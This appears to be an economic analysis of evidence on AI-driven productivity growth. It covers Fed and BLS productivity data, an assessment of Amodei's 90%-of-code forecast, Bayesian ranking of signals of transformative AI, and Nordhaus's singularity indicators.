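Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew by 0.07% over the year to early 2026, according to figures cited by the St. Louis Fed. The August update to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows a fall of 0.42% over the year to mid-2026. Without the adjustment, productivity rose by 1.1% over the same year, which suggests that firms got more output partly by running equipment for longer and working people harder. The adjusted series is erratic, with annualized quarterly growth ranging from -2.19% to 2.35% over the last four quarters, so both yearly figures are best read as roughly zero.

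Output per hour has done better. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* compares three periods:

| Period | Yearly growth in US business output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |

Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026) from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A month earlier, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had put the rise over the same period at 2.1%. That 0.3-point revision is larger than the OECD's lowest estimate of AI's yearly contribution, so revisions could easily hide a real effect of AI.

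The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the US has entered a period of high productivity growth. Using data to the end of 2025, the probability is 57% based on output per hour but only 21% based on total factor productivity. Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, while total factor productivity is meant to exclude that effect. The gap therefore fits an economy that is investing heavily in data centres without yet becoming much more efficient.

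The model's results would have been inconclusive in the 1990s too. When the San Francisco Fed's economists ran it on data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising and output per hour gave the more optimistic signal, but neither established that a boom had begun. The economists used today's revised data, so forecasters at the time would have been even less certain. So productivity statistics can take years to confirm a boom that is under way.

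AI probably didn't start the recent improvement in output per hour. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute it mostly to factors that predate generative AI. EIG, the policy organisation that published Goldschlag's proposals, notes that productivity accelerated while AI investment was still small, soon after a surge in new businesses and job changes. It adds that AI may have started contributing since then.

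Part of the productivity improvement may not be real. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that some official records omit unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If output and actual hours both grew by 2% but recorded hours grew by only 1%, productivity would appear to rise by about 1% when it hadn't changed.

Some evidence points the other way. Brynjolfsson estimated in February that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, and argued that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", according to Fortune (2026). He said several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm this. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared.

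An effect should appear early in the information sector, because its firms are among the heaviest users of AI. But Soto and colleagues, who group it with finance and professional services, find that productivity in this highly exposed group has roughly followed its earlier trend. They would treat a widening gap between industries with high and low exposure as a sign of broader change.

### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

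In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He expected programmers to keep specifying what software should do and making design decisions until AI took over those tasks too. Few forecasts have been stated so directly in terms of AI's share of code.

| Forecast | Deadline | What companies reported |
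|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Google: about 50% in autumn 2025. Anthropic: 70% to 90% in January 2026 |
| AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Google: 75% in April 2026. Anthropic: over 80% in May 2026 |

Amodei's forecast was too early, though perhaps by only a few months at Anthropic. He said in October 2025 that it had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but the company's later range of 70% to 90% supports that only at its upper end. Anthropic reported a figure of over 90% in its S-1, but for September 2026, a year after the forecast's deadline.

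The forecast also didn't specify whose code it covered. It was roughly right for Anthropic, but clearly wrong for the whole software industry. Google was far short of 90% at the deadline, and the *Science* study of code on GitHub put AI's share in the United States at about 29%.

Even so, Amodei anticipated the speed of change better than a simple extrapolation would have. Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 30% in April 2025. At that rate, it would have reached 35% in autumn 2025 and 40% in April 2026. The autumn estimate would have been 15 points too low, a smaller error than Amodei's 40 points. The April 2026 estimate would have been 35 points too low, while Amodei's "essentially all" was about 25 points too high.

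The effects were much smaller than one might have expected from AI's share of code. Employers advertised more software jobs on Indeed in April 2026 than a year earlier, and national productivity growth remained ordinary. Anthropic's progress in AI may have roughly doubled in speed, but people still led most of its research and development.

### How much should one reading change a forecast?

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI is near, meaning that it will arrive within five years. If a reading has probability *a* when transformative AI is near and probability *b* when it isn't, the new forecast is:

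0.3 × *a* / (0.3 × *a* + 0.7 × *b*)

Large software companies might report that AI writes most of their new code whether or not transformative AI is near. If the probability of such reports is 0.95 when it is near and 0.70 when it isn't, they raise a 30% forecast that it is near only to about 37%. Outside inspectors might instead confirm that AI completes most of a developer's research projects without human steering. If the probability of that finding is 0.40 when transformative AI is near and 0.05 when it isn't, it raises the same forecast to about 77%. These probabilities are illustrative, but the ratio between them determines how far the forecast moves. The research finding is less likely than the code reports in both cases, but it raises the forecast more because it is eight times as likely when transformative AI is near as when it isn't.

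The absence of a reading is informative too:

| Reading | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most new code at large software companies | 37% | 7% |
| AI completes most research projects without human steering | 77% | 21% |

AI's share of code is therefore more useful for ruling out transformative AI than for predicting it. If the share had stayed at 25% despite years of investment, forecasters would have had good reason to be much more sceptical. Its rise to 75% justifies only a small increase in the forecast probability.

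When several companies report that AI writes a high share of their code, the evidence for transformative AI is only slightly stronger than when one does. Many companies use the same few AI models and count code in similarly generous ways, so once one has reported a high share, others are likely to follow whether or not transformative AI is near. Five independent reports would raise the forecast from 30% to 66%, but five reports this closely related should leave it near 37%, the forecast after one.

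False positives most weaken readings that should be rare when transformative AI isn't near. If loose definitions of "human steering" raised the probability of the research reading in that case from 0.05 to 0.15, it would raise the forecast only to 53%. Outside checks therefore matter more for claims about research than for claims about code.

The same calculation gives a rough ranking of other possible readings, again with illustrative probabilities:

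| Reading | Probability if transformative AI is near | Probability if it isn't | Forecast, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders confirm that AI completes most of a developer's research projects without human steering | 0.40 | 0.05 | 77% |
| A developer's AI progress stays at twice its old pace for two more years | 0.50 | 0.15 | 59% |
| Output per worker grows by 10% a year at companies that use AI but don't sell it | 0.30 | 0.10 | 56% |
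| Executives report past gains from AI as often as past gains from other causes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 39% |
| AI writes most new code at large software companies | 0.95 | 0.70 | 37% |
| Half of US businesses use AI | 0.90 | 0.75 | 34% |
| Nearly all large companies mention AI on earnings calls | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31% |

A forecaster who expects AI to spread through ordinary firms before it transforms research would rank output per worker higher, though that signal would probably come late. The two research measures could give a much earlier signal if developers let outsiders see the evidence. A high share of AI-written code ranks low partly because Google DeepMind reported a high share but found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress.

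### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2021 whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", after which advances in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six signs to look for in national statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses three of them in its tracker:

| Nordhaus's sign | How the tracker treated it in July 2026 |
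|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Omitted as hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral evidence |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Omitted because the effect could go either way |
| Computing equipment and software become a larger share of capital | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| More productivity growth goes uncounted in official accounts | Omitted for now as hard to measure |

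Nordhaus's model explains why these signs would appear together. It assumes a fixed amount of labour, technology that makes capital 10% more effective each year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and information capital. Because the elasticity is above 1, firms can readily replace people with ever cheaper machines. Capital's share of income rises and growth accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes", as the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out. The post also notes that the data Nordhaus used contradicted four of his six predictions.

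Capital's share of income is a more specific sign of transformative AI than productivity growth, which many kinds of technology can raise. If the elasticity is below 1, as Jones and Tonetti assume, cheaper machines receive a smaller share of income, so a rising share for computers would be evidence that bottlenecks were easing. A rising share for capital in general is weaker evidence, because higher profits from market power would also raise it.

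Workers' share of US business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. That leaves about 47% for capital and other income. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80%. If capital's share rises at the rate he estimated, a little under half a percentage point a year, reaching 80% would take at least seven more decades. This projection is of little use if AI suddenly breaks the trend.

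The tracker's two strong signals are also less striking than they sound, because capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research were both rising long before ChatGPT. The Stanford researchers compare current values with a range centred on each indicator's 2010 level, so a steady long-term rise can count as strong evidence. If all 12 indicators varied at random around that level, two or three would still show mild or strong evidence. Six do, but several of them measure closely related kinds of capital.

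Interest rates are the only indicator in the tracker that might move early. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher rates before growth accelerated. Real interest rates are currently high enough to count as mild evidence, although government borrowing could raise them too.

### How forecasters have used company figures

Federal Reserve economists have mostly used company figures to judge which stage of AI adoption the economy has reached. Soto and colleagues combine capital spending from company filings with the Census Bureau's adoption survey, and conclude that the US is still building AI infrastructure and is not experiencing broad job displacement. The San Francisco Fed cites Kalyani and Li's evidence from earnings calls as a reason for optimism, but its probabilities of 57% and 21% come entirely from productivity data.

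Goldman Sachs compared company reports with economic outcomes and found "no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level", according to Lichtenberg. That is useful evidence of how far the benefits had spread by early 2026, but weak evidence of how fast AI research was moving.

Forecasters concerned with AI research use company figures in models of how research works. Kwa did this with Anthropic's volume of code, and Cotra with Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI raises their productivity. This can give much earlier warning than national statistics. However, both kinds of figure come from the same company, so they aren't independent, and a forecaster who treated them as separate evidence would become far too confident.
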